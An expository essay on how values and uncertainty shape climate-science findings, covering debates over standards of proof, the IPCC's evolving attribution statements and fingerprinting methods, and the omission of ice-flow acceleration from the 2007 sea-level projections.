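"Likely" starts at 66 per cent, so it leaves out the bottom of her range. "More likely than not" covers the whole range but also allows probabilities barely above 50 per cent. Suppose two towns will read her report. Ashby should prepare for drought if the probability is above 55 per cent. Barton, where preparing is more expensive, should prepare if it is above 64 per cent.

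| What the expert reports | Ashby (acts above 55%) | Barton (acts above 64%) |
|---|---|---|
| "60 to 92 per cent" | Prepares | Cannot tell |
| "Likely" | Prepares | Prepares |
| "More likely than not" | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

If she writes "likely", Barton will spend money based on a claim she doesn't fully believe, but if she writes "more likely than not", she withholds an answer that Ashby could have used. She cannot determine from the rainfall data which is worse.

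A follower of Jeffrey would tell her to report the range, as the IPCC's guidance allows. She would then not have to choose a term, but she would still have to decide how sure to be that the probability lies between 60 and 92 per cent. A range of 40 to 97 per cent would be more likely to contain the probability but would help neither town. Steele's argument is therefore strongest against a fixed list of words, but part of it still applies when the expert can choose her own numbers.

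### Choices made during the research

Heather Douglas extends Rudner's argument to decisions that scientists make well before they report results. *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes how philosophers once tried to keep values out of the testing of theories, even if values influenced how scientists came up with them. Her best-known example, from an earlier paper, is research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Toxicologists had to choose a significance level, decide whether ambiguous slides of rat liver showed tumours, and choose between a model with a safe dose and one without. Each choice made either false alarms or missed harms more likely.

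The drought expert's range could have a similar origin. Suppose the region's old rain gauges may have been faulty. The probability of more droughts is 92 per cent if researchers trust the gauges' readings and 60 per cent if they discard them. A team that decided early on to trust the readings would have reported "very likely", and readers would not have known there was a choice. Douglas thinks that when the evidence doesn't settle such a question, scientists should consider the consequences of error. Values can help to decide how much evidence is enough, but they are not themselves evidence, and she does not think scientists may choose whichever answer they would like to be true.

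The researchers could instead analyse the data both ways and publish both results. This is the best answer to Douglas when there are few choices, but ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 combinations.

Rougier and Crucifix (2014), in *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy*, note that a detailed climate model has over a hundred uncertain parameters, numbers that modellers must set without knowing their true values. The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that this makes it impossible to remove the influence of values. Over decades, modellers have worked harder on some things than others, perhaps on global temperature more than regional rainfall, partly because of what they and their funders cared about. Those priorities affect where a model is accurate and how uncertain its results appear. Dressel (2022) lists Winsberg among the philosophers who doubt that science can be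 free of values.

If modellers had always prioritised rainfall, the drought expert's range might be 50 to 80 per cent. She can't correct for this, because nobody built those models. Even testing the existing models thoroughly is slow. Rougier and Crucifix estimated that a proper study of the uncertainty in 2100, comparing several policies and scenarios, would need about 120,000 simulated years, which would have taken one research centre about a century with the models of the time. They complained that modelling centres were using their computers for finer detail instead.

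Winsberg's argument shows that a probability from a climate model depends partly on what people once thought worth modelling. It doesn't show that the modellers weighed false alarms against missed harms, as Rudner's scientist does, and it gives no reason to think the probabilities are too high rather than too low. A critic who cites it to dismiss a drought warning has to accept that the danger could just as easily be greater than estimated.

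### Betz's defence of hedging

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that scientists can avoid value judgements by wording their findings carefully. They can give a range, state an assumption, or say only that something is possible. Betz thinks they can weaken a claim this way until it is as certain as "coal burns", which people take for granted whatever is at stake. Nobody then needs to ask whether the evidence is strong enough. He offers the IPCC's graded statements as an example.

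The drought expert could weaken "likely" to "more likely than not", then to "possible". Each change makes the statement less likely to be wrong but also less useful to a town planner. Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, doubt that many findings can be both as certain as "coal burns" and useful for policy. Scientists could say with great confidence that the average temperature will change by somewhere between −5°C and 15°C over the next century, but no government could plan with that. Ward and Creel also cite Hicks's objection that deciding which doubts are reasonable is itself a value judgement.

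The expert might instead write, "If the climate model is correct, the probability is 60 to 92 per cent." Rougier and Crucifix reject this hedge, saying a scientist might as well begin by "assuming that the currency of the US is the jam doughnut". A planner needs to know what will happen in the real climate, and a scientist who won't judge how wrong the model is leaves that judgement to someone less able to make it.

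Hedging also makes a claim less likely to be false but more likely to omit a warning that somebody needed. Betz's defence works for findings that are useful with little hedging, such as that the planet has warmed, but it works less well for uncertain risks, which are the ones people usually want proved. Ward and Creel still favour hedging in many cases, for a political reason. When an unhedged claim depends on standards that many citizens don't share, a hedged one gives citizens a reason they can all assess.

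### Whose probability it is

Jeffrey wants scientists to report probabilities, but it is unclear whose probabilities the IPCC reports. Rougier and Crucifix argue that a probability for the future climate must be a person's judgement, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the limits of what people know. They explain such a probability as a bet. If you think an event has a 70 per cent probability, you should be willing to pay up to 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if it happens. On this reading, the drought expert would buy a ticket at 60p or less, sell one at 92p or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between.

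Rougier and Crucifix criticise the IPCC's 2010 guidance for never defining probability. They also say "no one owns the judgements" in the IPCC's reports, since no individual would stake anything on them. They advise policymakers to consult a climate scientist who knows the reports and will give a personal view.

Dethier (2023) argues in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that the IPCC's likelihoods are not anyone's degree of belief. The sixth report's estimate of how much humans had warmed the planet by 2010–2019 drew on three studies. One used Bayesian methods, which start from a prior and give a probability that the true value lies within a range. Another used classical confidence intervals, which give no such probability. The IPCC took the narrowest range, in tenths of a degree, that covered all three results, 0.8 to 1.3°C, and called it "likely".

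Dethier concludes that a likelihood term is only a score for how well a finding fits the evidence, according to the best method available. Readers can use such scores to compare findings, but they can't safely put them directly into the formula for the action threshold, which uses the probability that the harm is real.

Dethier's account fits how the IPCC arrives at many of its numbers, but those numbers do not come from statistical methods alone. The fifth report downgraded a range for past greenhouse-gas warming from "very likely" to "likely", as it did for its projections of future warming. Even if the result was not anyone's degree of belief, scientists had to decide how cautious to be, which is the kind of decision Rudner had in mind.

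### Deciding with probability and confidence together

The action threshold uses a single probability, while many IPCC findings give a range and a confidence level. *Climate Change Assessments* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2017) proposes a way to use both the range and the confidence level. Under this proposal, the more that is at stake, the more confidence a decision-maker should require in the probabilities behind the decision.

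1. Scientists give a range of probabilities for the outcome at each of several confidence levels. The ranges widen as confidence rises.
2. The decision-maker chooses a confidence level, based on how much is at stake and how cautious to be.
3. The decision-maker applies a rule for choosing with a range of probabilities. A common one is to work out the average result of each option at whichever probability in the range is worst for it, and pick the option that does best.

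Suppose the drought expert has medium confidence in a range of 70 to 85 per cent and high confidence in 60 to 92 per cent. A garden centre is considering stocking water butts, and a company is considering building a desalination plant to sell water. Each will make money only if droughts increase, and will break even if it does nothing.

| | Garden centre | Desalination company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if droughts increase | £3,500 | £35 million |
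| Loss if they do not | £6,500 | £65 million |
| Confidence required | Medium | High |
| Range of probabilities | 70–85% | 60–92% |
| Average result at the worst probability | £500 gain | £5 million loss |

The garden centre should stock the water butts, but the company should not build the plant. Under ordinary decision theory, both should make the same choice, because the company's gains and losses are just the garden centre's multiplied by 10,000. Bradley and colleagues think it is reasonable to be more cautious when so much more is at stake.

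Requiring more confidence can favour action against a harm, so it is not the same as requiring more proof of that harm. Suppose a city would lose £100 million if droughts increased and could prevent the loss by spending £90 million. The city's worst case is the highest probability of increased drought in the range. With medium confidence that is 85 per cent, giving an average loss of £85 million, so the city should not pay. With high confidence it is 92 per cent, giving an average loss of £92 million, so the city should pay. The stricter requirement therefore favours protecting the city, although it counts against the desalination plant.

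The proposal keeps much of Jeffrey's division of labour. Scientists supply the ranges and confidence levels, and decision-makers judge what is at stake and how cautious to be. But Bradley and colleagues found no case in which the IPCC gave the probability of the same outcome at more than one confidence level. The drought expert could write either "likely, medium confidence" or "more likely than not, high confidence", and her choice may suggest to readers how cautious they ought to be. Bradley and colleagues therefore want the IPCC to report more than one level where it can, and to ask policymakers early on which levels they need.

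The main objection is that scientists have no principled way to decide which probabilities belong at which confidence level. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* makes this case using climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Most published estimates use only part of the evidence, such as ancient climates or recent temperatures, so they don't represent what anyone believes given all the evidence. Sorting them into levels would produce ranges with no clear meaning. Scientists could combine all the evidence first, but they have rarely done so even for climate sensitivity, which they have studied more than most quantities. And if every probability rested on the same evidence, it is hard to see why some should deserve more confidence than others.

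In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply to a critic that their proposal doesn't commit the IPCC to any particular procedure for judging confidence, and that the sixth report used a version of the procedure the critic attacked. This is a fair defence of the general idea, but the proposal is still difficult to apply because two teams may mean different things by "high confidence". Bradley and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that the IPCC would need a common scale to prevent this.

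### What follows for the demand for proof

If Rudner is right, no standard of proof is neutral, whether a scientist calls the risk of drought demonstrated at 70 per cent or a minister insists on 95. Critics are then entitled to ask what standard the scientists used and why. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgements. Being open about them also helps to prevent the same caution from being counted twice. If the drought expert writes "more likely than not" to avoid a false alarm, and the minister then demands extra certainty for the same reason, neither has guarded against a missed harm.

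If Jeffrey is right, it is a mistake to ask scientists whether they have demonstrated a risk. They can report that the probability of more droughts is between 60 and 92 per cent, and the minister has to decide whether that is high enough to act on. "The science isn't settled" would then not be a reason to wait. To justify waiting, the minister would have to argue that preparing needlessly is so much worse than being caught unprepared that even a 92 per cent chance of more droughts is too low to act on.

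## How the IPCC concluded that humans are warming the climate

The IPCC's best-known finding is that humans are warming the climate. The panel had little observational evidence of this when it wrote its first report in 1990, but by 2021 it considered human-caused warming a fact. In the statements it published in between, it expressed growing certainty and also changed the claim itself.

### Five wordings

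*Detection and Attribution of Climate Change* (Bindoff, Stott and colleagues, 2013), a chapter of the IPCC's fifth report, quotes the panel's 1995, 2001 and 2007 statements on human influence and explains the 2013 one. *Human Influence on the Climate System* (Eyring, Gillett and colleagues, 2021), the matching chapter of the sixth report, gives the most recent statement.

| Year | What the IPCC asserted | Certainty | What was new |
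|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Humans have a discernible influence on the global climate | "The balance of evidence suggests" | Enough observational evidence to pick out a human influence, which the 1990 report lacked |
| 2001 | The increase in greenhouse gases caused most of the warming of the last fifty years | Likely | A distinct greenhouse-gas signal in the temperature record |
| 2007 | The human-caused increase in greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Very likely | More kinds of observation, better and more varied models, more methods of analysis |
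| 2013 | Human activities caused more than half of the warming from 1951 to 2010 | Extremely likely | Eleven more years of data in the main analyses, new models, closer study of errors in the temperature records |
| 2021 | Human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land since pre-industrial times | Unequivocal | Greater warming, analyses reaching back to 1850–1900, combined evidence from across the climate system |

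The 1995 statement gives no amount, and would have been true even if humans had caused only a tenth of the warming. The 2001 statement is much stronger, because it names greenhouse gases as the cause and "most" means more than half. The 2007 statement makes almost the same claim as the 2001 one, but raises its probability from at least 66 per cent to at least 90.

The IPCC raised its rating from "very likely" in 2007 to "extremely likely" in 2013 partly by changing the claim it was rating. The blog RealClimate printed the two sentences side by side. The 2007 sentence attributes warming to greenhouse gases, while the 2013 sentence attributes it to greenhouse gases and other human influences together. In 2013 the IPCC still rated the claim about greenhouse gases alone "very likely".

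The other human influences are mainly aerosols, tiny particles of pollution that on balance cool the planet. Between 1951 and 2010 the planet warmed by about 0.6°C. That could be the result of 0.9°C of warming from greenhouse gases and 0.3°C of cooling from aerosols, or of 1.2°C of warming and 0.6°C of cooling. The two influences have similar patterns in space and time, so researchers find it hard to tell which pair is right. They can estimate the total human contribution much more precisely.

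Like the 1995 sentence, and unlike those in between, the 2021 sentence asserts a human influence without giving an amount. The IPCC had already called it "virtually certain" in 2013 that humans had warmed the climate system, meaning a probability of at least 99 per cent, and in 2021 it stated this as fact. Eyring and colleagues give the amount separately, with a best estimate of 1.07°C of human-caused warming by 2010–2019 and a "likely" range of 0.8 to 1.3°C.

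### How fingerprinting works

Much of the evidence for these statements comes from detection and attribution. Detection means showing that the climate has changed by more than chance fluctuations would explain, and attribution means working out the causes. The IPCC's *Frequently Asked Questions* define natural variability as variation from causes other than human influence. Natural variability includes fluctuations within the climate system, such as El Niño, and the effects of outside factors, such as volcanoes and the sun. Attribution studies treat these outside factors as possible causes of the change and the internal fluctuations as noise.

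*Celebrating the Anniversary of Three Key Events in Climate Change Science* (Santer, Bonfils and colleagues, 2019) traces the statistical method to a 1979 paper by Klaus Hasselmann. Researchers had been testing thousands of points on the map one by one, although neighbouring places tend to warm and cool together. Hasselmann proposed testing the whole pattern at once. Different causes leave different patterns, which climate scientists call fingerprints.

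Bindoff and colleagues demonstrate the method with a simplified study of the global average temperature from 1861 to 2012.

1. Find the expected patterns. Researchers run climate models with only the human influences changing, and then with only the sun and volcanoes changing. Each set of runs gives a curve of expected temperature over time.
2. Fit the patterns to the observations. A regression finds the multiples of the two curves that together best match the temperature record:

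   observed temperature = (a × human pattern) + (b × natural pattern) + internal variability

The multipliers a and b are called scaling factors. In this example a is 0.9 and b is 0.7, so the models overstated the response to human influence by about 10 per cent.
3. The researchers measure the noise by taking model runs in which no outside influence changes and putting stretches of them through the same regression in place of the observations. Chance fluctuations scatter the resulting scaling factors around zero, and the scatter shows how far a and b could be wrong by chance.
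4. The researchers test the scaling factors. If the whole uncertainty range for a is above zero, they have detected a human influence. If the range also includes one, the size of the simulated response agrees with the observations. In the example, the human factor passes both tests, but the natural factor is above zero and significantly below one.
5. The researchers check whether the part of the record that the patterns don't explain resembles the models' internal variability. If it doesn't, the study may have missed a cause.

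The scaling factors make the result less dependent on the models. A model twice as sensitive to carbon dioxide would simulate twice as much warming, but the regression would halve the scaling factor, leaving the estimate of human-caused warming unchanged. That estimate, 0.6 to 0.9°C between 1951 and 2010 in the example, depends on the shape of the simulated warming and not on its size. The method could therefore still fail if every model had the shape wrong.

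Full-scale studies use maps as well as the global average, which helps to separate the effects of greenhouse gases from those of aerosols. They also need physical arguments, because a regression can attribute warming only to the causes that researchers include in it. Two findings count against the sun, an obvious alternative cause. Satellites show that its output fell slightly between 1986 and 2008, and a brighter sun would not produce the observed combination of a warmer lower atmosphere and a cooler stratosphere.

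### How expert judgement lowered the stated certainty

Fingerprint studies typically produce significance tests and confidence intervals, which the IPCC converts into likelihood terms. When Bindoff and colleagues wrote that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused more than half of the warming, they meant that a test had rejected, at the 10 per cent level, the hypothesis that the gases had caused less than half.

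Strictly, that differs from a 90 per cent probability, but only slightly in this case. If the claim had even odds before the test and the test had 80 per cent power, the probability after a significant result would be 89 per cent. The known physics of carbon dioxide justifies starting with better than even odds.

Before choosing a likelihood term, the IPCC also lowered the certainty that the individual studies implied, because the models might share an error, such as too little vertical detail, and because results varied with the period that researchers analysed and with some of their statistical settings. The range for greenhouse-gas warming between 1951 and 2010, 0.5 to 1.3°C, is therefore only "likely". Readers cannot tell from this term how much of the remaining doubt came from the data and how much the IPCC added.

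The headline claim, that humans had caused more than half of the observed warming, was also cautious. Half of the warming was about 0.3°C, but Bindoff and colleagues put the total human contribution at 0.6 to 0.8°C, which suggests that humans caused roughly all of it. They acknowledge that attribution research tends to focus more on whether the human influence could be zero than on how large it might be.

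### Five sigma

Santer and colleagues applied a stricter standard to satellite measurements. Since late 1978, satellites have measured microwaves emitted by oxygen molecules, which indicate the temperature of broad layers of the atmosphere. Three research groups turn these measurements into temperature records, each correcting in its own way for problems such as drifting orbits.

The fingerprint was the average pattern of warming in the lower atmosphere across 37 climate models. For each year from 1979, Santer and colleagues measured how closely the satellite map resembled this pattern. They compared the upward trend in the resemblance (the signal) with trends of the same length in simulations without outside influences (the noise). These simulations covered 7,200 years, 200 from each of 36 models. They counted the fingerprint as detected from the year when the signal-to-noise ratio passed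 a threshold and stayed above it.

Physicists express such a ratio in sigmas, or standard deviations. At five sigma, the observed trend is five times the typical size of a chance trend.

| Source of the satellite record | Detection at three sigma | Detection at five sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Satellite Applications and Research | 1998 | 2003 |
| Remote Sensing Systems | 1998 | 2005 |
| University of Alabama in Huntsville | 2002 | 2016 |

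Two of the three records had therefore reached five sigma by 2005, and all three had by 2016. The Alabama record reached that level despite consistently showing less warming than the others.

If natural fluctuations behave as they do in the models, they would produce a match this strong, at five sigma, about once in 3.5 million tries, compared with once in 741 at three sigma. Physicists waited for five-sigma evidence before announcing the Higgs boson, and climate scientists have now met the same standard on this one question.

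Some press reports have misread five sigma as a "one in a million" chance that humans are not warming the planet. Five sigma corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. Like any p-value, this is the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong if only internal fluctuations were at work, not the probability that only internal fluctuations were at work. It also depends on the models being right about internal variability. A 1 in 1,000 chance that they were badly wrong would be a far greater source of doubt than the 1 in 3.5 million.

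The five-sigma result also does not show how much of the warming is human-caused. By itself, it does not rule out the sun and volcanoes as causes, because the model runs used to derive the fingerprint included their effects, while the runs used to estimate the noise did not. The case against those causes comes from other evidence, such as satellite measurements of the sun.

Anyone who had insisted on five-sigma evidence from the satellites would have waited between 25 and 38 years, depending on the record used. Santer and colleagues recall that in 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by Jule Charney foresaw this kind of delay. Because the oceans absorb heat and delay the visible warming, the panel said, people might get no warning until the air held enough carbon dioxide to make an appreciable change in climate inevitable.

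### The probability that humans were the cause

Neither a scaling factor nor a sigma is the probability that one thing caused another. Hannart and Naveau (2017), in *Probabilities of causation of climate changes*, try to calculate that probability directly, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. They distinguish three meanings of "cause":

- A necessary cause is one without which the event would not have happened, though other things may have been needed too.
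- A sufficient cause is one that would bring the event about, though the event could also happen without it.
- A necessary and sufficient cause is both.

Let p be the probability of the event with human influence, and q its probability without. If human influence never makes the event less likely, and nothing else affects both the influence and the event, the formulas are simple:

probability of necessary causation = 1 − q/p

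probability of sufficient causation = 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − q)

probability of necessary and sufficient causation = p − q

Hannart and Naveau suggest that a judge assigning blame for a past event will care most about necessary causation, while a policymaker deciding how to prevent another will care more about sufficient causation.

The answers depend on how researchers define the event. "Global warming" could mean any upward trend in temperature, a trend at least as steep as the observed one, or something in between. The following invented probabilities show the effect.

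| Definition of "global warming" | p | q | Necessary | Sufficient | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any upward trend | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| An intermediate trend | 96% | 4% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| At least the observed trend | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Human influence is sufficient to cause an upward trend of some kind, but it may not be necessary, because such a trend could easily happen without it. A trend as steep as the observed one could hardly happen without human influence, but human influence doesn't guarantee a trend that steep. Among the thresholds that the real climate passed, Hannart and Naveau choose the one that maximizes p − q, the probability that human influence is both necessary and sufficient. They prefer this probability for long-term changes because it can't be higher than the probability of necessary causation or that of sufficient causation. For single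 extreme events, they use the probability of necessary causation.

The method was tested on surface temperatures from 1910 to 2000, averaged by decade in each of six regions to give 54 numbers. Simulations from one French climate model, with and without human influence, showed which combination of these numbers best distinguished the two cases. The calculation allowed for internal variability and for errors in the model, the measurements and the sampling.

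The calculated probability that human influence was a necessary and sufficient cause of the observed change was 0.9999. It was 0.978 using the global average alone and 0.9994 using only the differences between regions and decades. Most of the evidence therefore came from those differences, which get much less public attention than the average.

Hannart and Naveau put the chance of error at 1 in 10,000, whereas they take "extremely likely" to mean a chance of 1 in 20. To lower their probability from 0.9999 to 0.95, they would have to multiply their estimate of the uncertainty by 2.4. They suspect that the IPCC's experts allowed for extra uncertainty without saying so, but they think a factor of 2.4 is too large to explain the whole difference. They also attribute part of it to the usual form of fingerprinting, which concentrates on the patterns in which the climate naturally varies most, and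 which are therefore the noisiest. When they restricted their own method to those patterns, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.992.

However, the calculation is not directly comparable with the IPCC's statement that humans had caused more than half of the warming since 1951. Human influence could be necessary and sufficient for temperatures to pass a chosen threshold without having caused more than half of the rise. "Extremely likely" also means at least 95 per cent, which includes 0.9999. And a figure as extreme as 0.9999 from one model depends heavily on assumptions about very rare fluctuations. The calculation is better evidence that the IPCC was cautious than of the exact probability.

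The method does not always make human influence look more certain. A 2013 study by Kate Marvel and Céline Bonfils concluded that changes in global rainfall since 1979 were "likely" to be human-caused, which implies a probability of at least 0.66. Hannart and Naveau used the same study's index of rainfall and got 0.43, or "about as likely as not". Humans may still have affected rainfall, because human influence can be a necessary cause without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Using later evidence, Eyring and colleagues judged it "likely" that humans had contributed to large-scale changes in rainfall since the mid-20th century.

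Even a probability of 0.9999 would fall short of the physicists' five-sigma standard, since it corresponds to 3.7 sigma. The satellite study reached five sigma partly because it addressed a narrower question, whether internal variability could explain the match, and its odds did not account for errors in the models.

### Objections and replies

All these methods need an estimate of how much the climate would vary by itself, which nobody can observe. Thermometer records are short, and greenhouse gases, volcanoes and the sun were affecting the climate throughout the period they cover. Researchers therefore rely mostly on models. If the models understate slow natural swings, fingerprint studies will give more false alarms than their significance levels imply.

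According to Bindoff and colleagues, climate models would have to understate the natural variability of surface temperature by a factor of at least three for that variability to explain the warming since 1951, and comparisons with observations show no sign of such a large error. For the satellite record, Santer and colleagues calculate that understating variability by a factor of two or more would undo detection at three sigma. The models seem to exaggerate variability slightly over periods of 5 to 20 years, but Santer and colleagues cannot rule out that they significantly understate it over 30 to 40 years, for which there is much less data to compare.

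Warming in the northern hemisphere since 1951 is far outside the range of natural trends of similar length in temperature reconstructions of the past thousand years, which use evidence such as tree rings. This is only a partial check on the models, because the reconstructions are too uncertain to show whether the models simulate slow natural variability correctly. The objection is a good reason not to take "one in 3.5 million" literally, but it would overturn the conclusion only if the models had an error much larger than anyone has found.

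Some critics point to a natural cycle in which North Atlantic temperatures seem to rise and fall over about 70 years. Several studies attribute part of the rapid warming of the 1980s and 1990s to this cycle, but the temperature record covers only about two such cycles. Some of the studies also assumed that human-caused warming proceeded at a constant rate, so an acceleration in that warming could look like part of the cycle. Bindoff and colleagues estimated that the cycle contributed considerably less than 0.1°C to warming since 1951.

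Other researchers apply methods from economics directly to the temperature record, without using climate models. Most also find a human influence, but Beenstock and colleagues (2012) found no consistent long-run relationship between carbon dioxide and temperature. Bindoff and colleagues reply that this result is hard to interpret because the carbon dioxide figures combined ice-core data with later measurements of the air. They add that another team did find a relationship between temperature and the total warming influence of all the drivers. These methods still have to assume a statistical model of how temperature behaves, and the answer can depend on that assumption.

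Critics also object to the statistics of fingerprinting. Researchers often reduce the noise to its 10 or 20 largest patterns, and the number is fairly arbitrary. The check on what the fit leaves unexplained is weak, so a study can pass it with unrealistic variability. With some individual models, researchers could not detect the greenhouse-gas pattern, or the fit failed the check.

The results vary less when researchers average several models, and a newer method that does not depend on the cut-off also detects human influence. Santer and colleagues did not need to adjust the fingerprint to reduce noise, which is the disputed step. If Hannart and Naveau are right about the choice of patterns, the usual studies understate the evidence. The statistical criticisms matter more for rainfall and for individual regions, where the human signal is small compared with the noise.

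Eyring and colleagues also caution that a model's agreement with the record is weaker evidence if modellers have adjusted the model to reproduce past warming. Scaling factors help because they remove the dependence on how much warming the model simulates, but they cannot correct a wrong pattern.

### The latest estimates

Later work has focused on the amount of warming. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) is an annual update of the IPCC's figures that uses the methods of the sixth report. It estimates that humans had warmed the planet by 1.37°C by 2025, compared with 1850–1900, with a "likely" range of 1.1 to 1.7°C.

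| Cause | Warming by 2025 | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 1.63°C | 1.1 to 2.1°C |
| Other human influences | −0.26°C | −0.8 to 0.2°C |
| All human influences | 1.37°C | 1.1 to 1.7°C |
| Sun and volcanoes | 0.04°C | −0.1 to 0.2°C |

Human-caused warming for 2016–2025 is estimated at 1.24°C, compared with 1.26°C of observed warming. Repeating the IPCC's sixth report's calculation for 2010–2019 with newer data and updated methods again gave 1.07°C.

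Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming was increasing by 0.27°C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4°C, the same as in the previous year's assessment. At that rate, human-caused warming will reach 1.5°C in about 2030. The rate is harder to estimate than the total. They combine three methods, and one of them, a form of fingerprinting, gives a higher rate than the other two. They attribute the difference to internal variability, which remains in that method's estimate of the human signal because there are too few model runs to average it out.

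## West Antarctica and the sea-level projections of 2007

Researchers who attribute past warming to humans can check their climate models against more than a century of temperature records. The IPCC had no comparable model for the fast-moving ice at the edges of Greenland and Antarctica when it wrote its fourth report, published in 2007. The report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but that range left out any future acceleration of the ice. The West Antarctic ice sheet alone could raise the sea by three to six metres if it disintegrated, though this would take at least a few centuries.

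### What the range contained

The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives a range of sea-level rise for each of six emissions scenarios, calculated by adding up several contributions. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf, a member of the German delegation that year, listed the best estimates for the warmest scenario in a post on RealClimate (2007).

| Contribution by the 2090s, warmest scenario | Best estimate |
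|---|---|
| Sea water expanding as it warms | 28 cm |
| Melting of glaciers outside Greenland and Antarctica | 12 cm |
| Snowfall and surface melting on the two ice sheets | −3 cm |
| Faster ice flow, held at its 1993–2003 rate | 3 cm |
| Total | 40 cm |

The range around this total is 26 to 59 centimetres, and the 18 comes from the coolest scenario.

An ice sheet gains ice from snowfall and loses it by melting at the surface and flowing into the sea. Models could calculate snowfall and surface melting. They projected more snow in Antarctica, which would lower the sea by 2 to 14 centimetres, depending on the scenario and the model. No model could calculate how the flow would change, so the IPCC assumed that the extra flow of 1993 to 2003 would continue at the same rate. The projected range of sea-level rise therefore included the effect of increased snowfall in Antarctica but not of any further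 increase in ice flow, which was already raising the sea.

The chapter also tried two other assumptions. If the extra flow faded, the sea would rise 2 centimetres less. If it grew in step with global temperature, the top of the range would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher. The IPCC could not judge how likely any of the three assumptions was, and the summary for policymakers warned that larger values were possible. Even the published range had no likelihood term, because it described only the spread of the model results.

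Rahmstorf had two further reasons to think 59 centimetres was not the worst case. The models had produced a rise of 1.2 millimetres a year for 1961 to 2003, but the measured rise was 1.8. The sea-level figures also left out the extra warming that would follow if the land and oceans absorbed less carbon dioxide, although the accompanying temperature figures included it. He estimated that including this warming would add about 15 centimetres to the top of the sea-level range.

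### How the range lost its caveat

The IPCC stated in the heading of its sea-level table that the projections excluded rapid ice flow, and it explained the exclusion in the text below. Many news reports nevertheless said that the panel had cut its upper estimate from 88 centimetres to 59. The higher figure came from its third report, *The Scientific Basis* (2001), which projected a rise of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100.

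The third report's upper limit of 88 centimetres included 18 centimetres for uncertainty about ice on land, ran to a slightly later date than the fourth report's limit of 59, and covered 95 per cent of the model results instead of 90. With those differences removed, Rahmstorf's figures give an upper limit of about 62 centimetres for the third report. Expectations had barely changed, and scientists had become less sure about the ice sheets, but readers saw a lower and narrower range.

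Some publications repeated the caveat. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Future Sea Level Changes* gave the range, the assumption about ice flow and the higher figures that would follow if the flow increased. Scienceline's *The Iceflow Cometh* (2007) opened with what the estimates left out. *Global sea-level rise* (Pravettoni, 2010), a graphic for an environmental information centre, mentioned the omission only after stating that sea level "will vary from 18 cm to 59 cm by 2100".

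William Anderegg and colleagues found that only about 30 per cent of media reports on the projections mentioned that the ice-sheet changes were left out, according to CIRES's *Errors in Climate Science May Hide Real Risks* (2014), a summary from an environmental research institute at the University of Colorado. However, Mother Jones' *A Flood of Unusual Accuracy* (2011) reports that a study of seven American and British newspapers between 1989 and 2009 found that journalists had represented sea-level projections very well. Both findings can be true, since a newspaper that prints "18 to 59 centimetres" has reported the projection correctly even if it doesn't mention what the projection excludes.

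### How the IPCC's authors made the choice

*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) uses interviews and IPCC documents to reconstruct the decision. In 2001 the panel had considered West Antarctica stable for the coming century, and had given a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it might lose ice after that. During work on the fourth report, new observations showed parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than in the models, and the old consensus collapsed before anyone had a new model to replace it.

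Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) list four options in *Climate change prediction*. The IPCC's authors could have:

- used the existing ice-sheet models and explained their faults;
- made several rough estimates by simpler methods and published them all;
- presented their range as a probable minimum;
- projected only what they could calculate well, and held the extra ice flow constant.

They chose the last option. They considered the rough estimates, but research on such methods was only just emerging and had not been peer reviewed. Several of them later said in interviews that they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had. Skeptical Science's *How the IPCC is more likely to underestimate the climate response* cites a similar defence from 2008, in which Solomon and others pointed out that the report had openly stated there was no consensus about rapid ice loss.

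Other IPCC teams faced similar gaps and still published numbers, so the lack of a model does not fully explain the choice. The team working on climate sensitivity showed the whole spread of conflicting estimates. The working group on impacts gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and stated its confidence in that range. O'Reilly and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how the IPCC selected its writing teams and divided the subject among chapters. Nobody they interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus.

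The German delegation proposed removing ice flow from the table and discussing it only in the text. The numbers would have been slightly lower, but readers could have seen exactly what they included. Rahmstorf recalls that no other delegation supported the idea, and that the IPCC's authors said, among other things, that they could not recalculate the figures quickly enough.

The climate scientist Judith Curry, who often criticises the IPCC, found no misconduct in this history. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012) she blamed overconfidence in the third report and a failure in the fourth to explain what had changed. She would have published the full range of plausible outcomes, including rough calculations, and judged how likely each was where possible. On this point she agrees with many of the scientists who think the IPCC understates the danger.

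### Why the ice sheet could retreat unstably

Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on rock far below sea level. A glacier's grounding line is where it lifts off the rock and begins to float. The ice continues past this line as a floating shelf, which often presses against islands or the sides of a bay and holds back the glacier behind it.

In many parts of West Antarctica, the rock under the ice slopes downwards inland. If warm sea water thins the ice shelf, the grounding line, where the ice begins to float, can retreat down the slope into thicker ice. Thicker ice flows faster across the grounding line, so the glacier loses more ice and the line retreats again. Glaciologists call this marine ice-sheet instability. It can continue without further warming, although a strong ice shelf or a rise in the rock can stop it. Much of the concern is about Thwaites Glacier, which holds enough ice to raise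 the sea by about 65 centimetres and helps hold back its neighbours.

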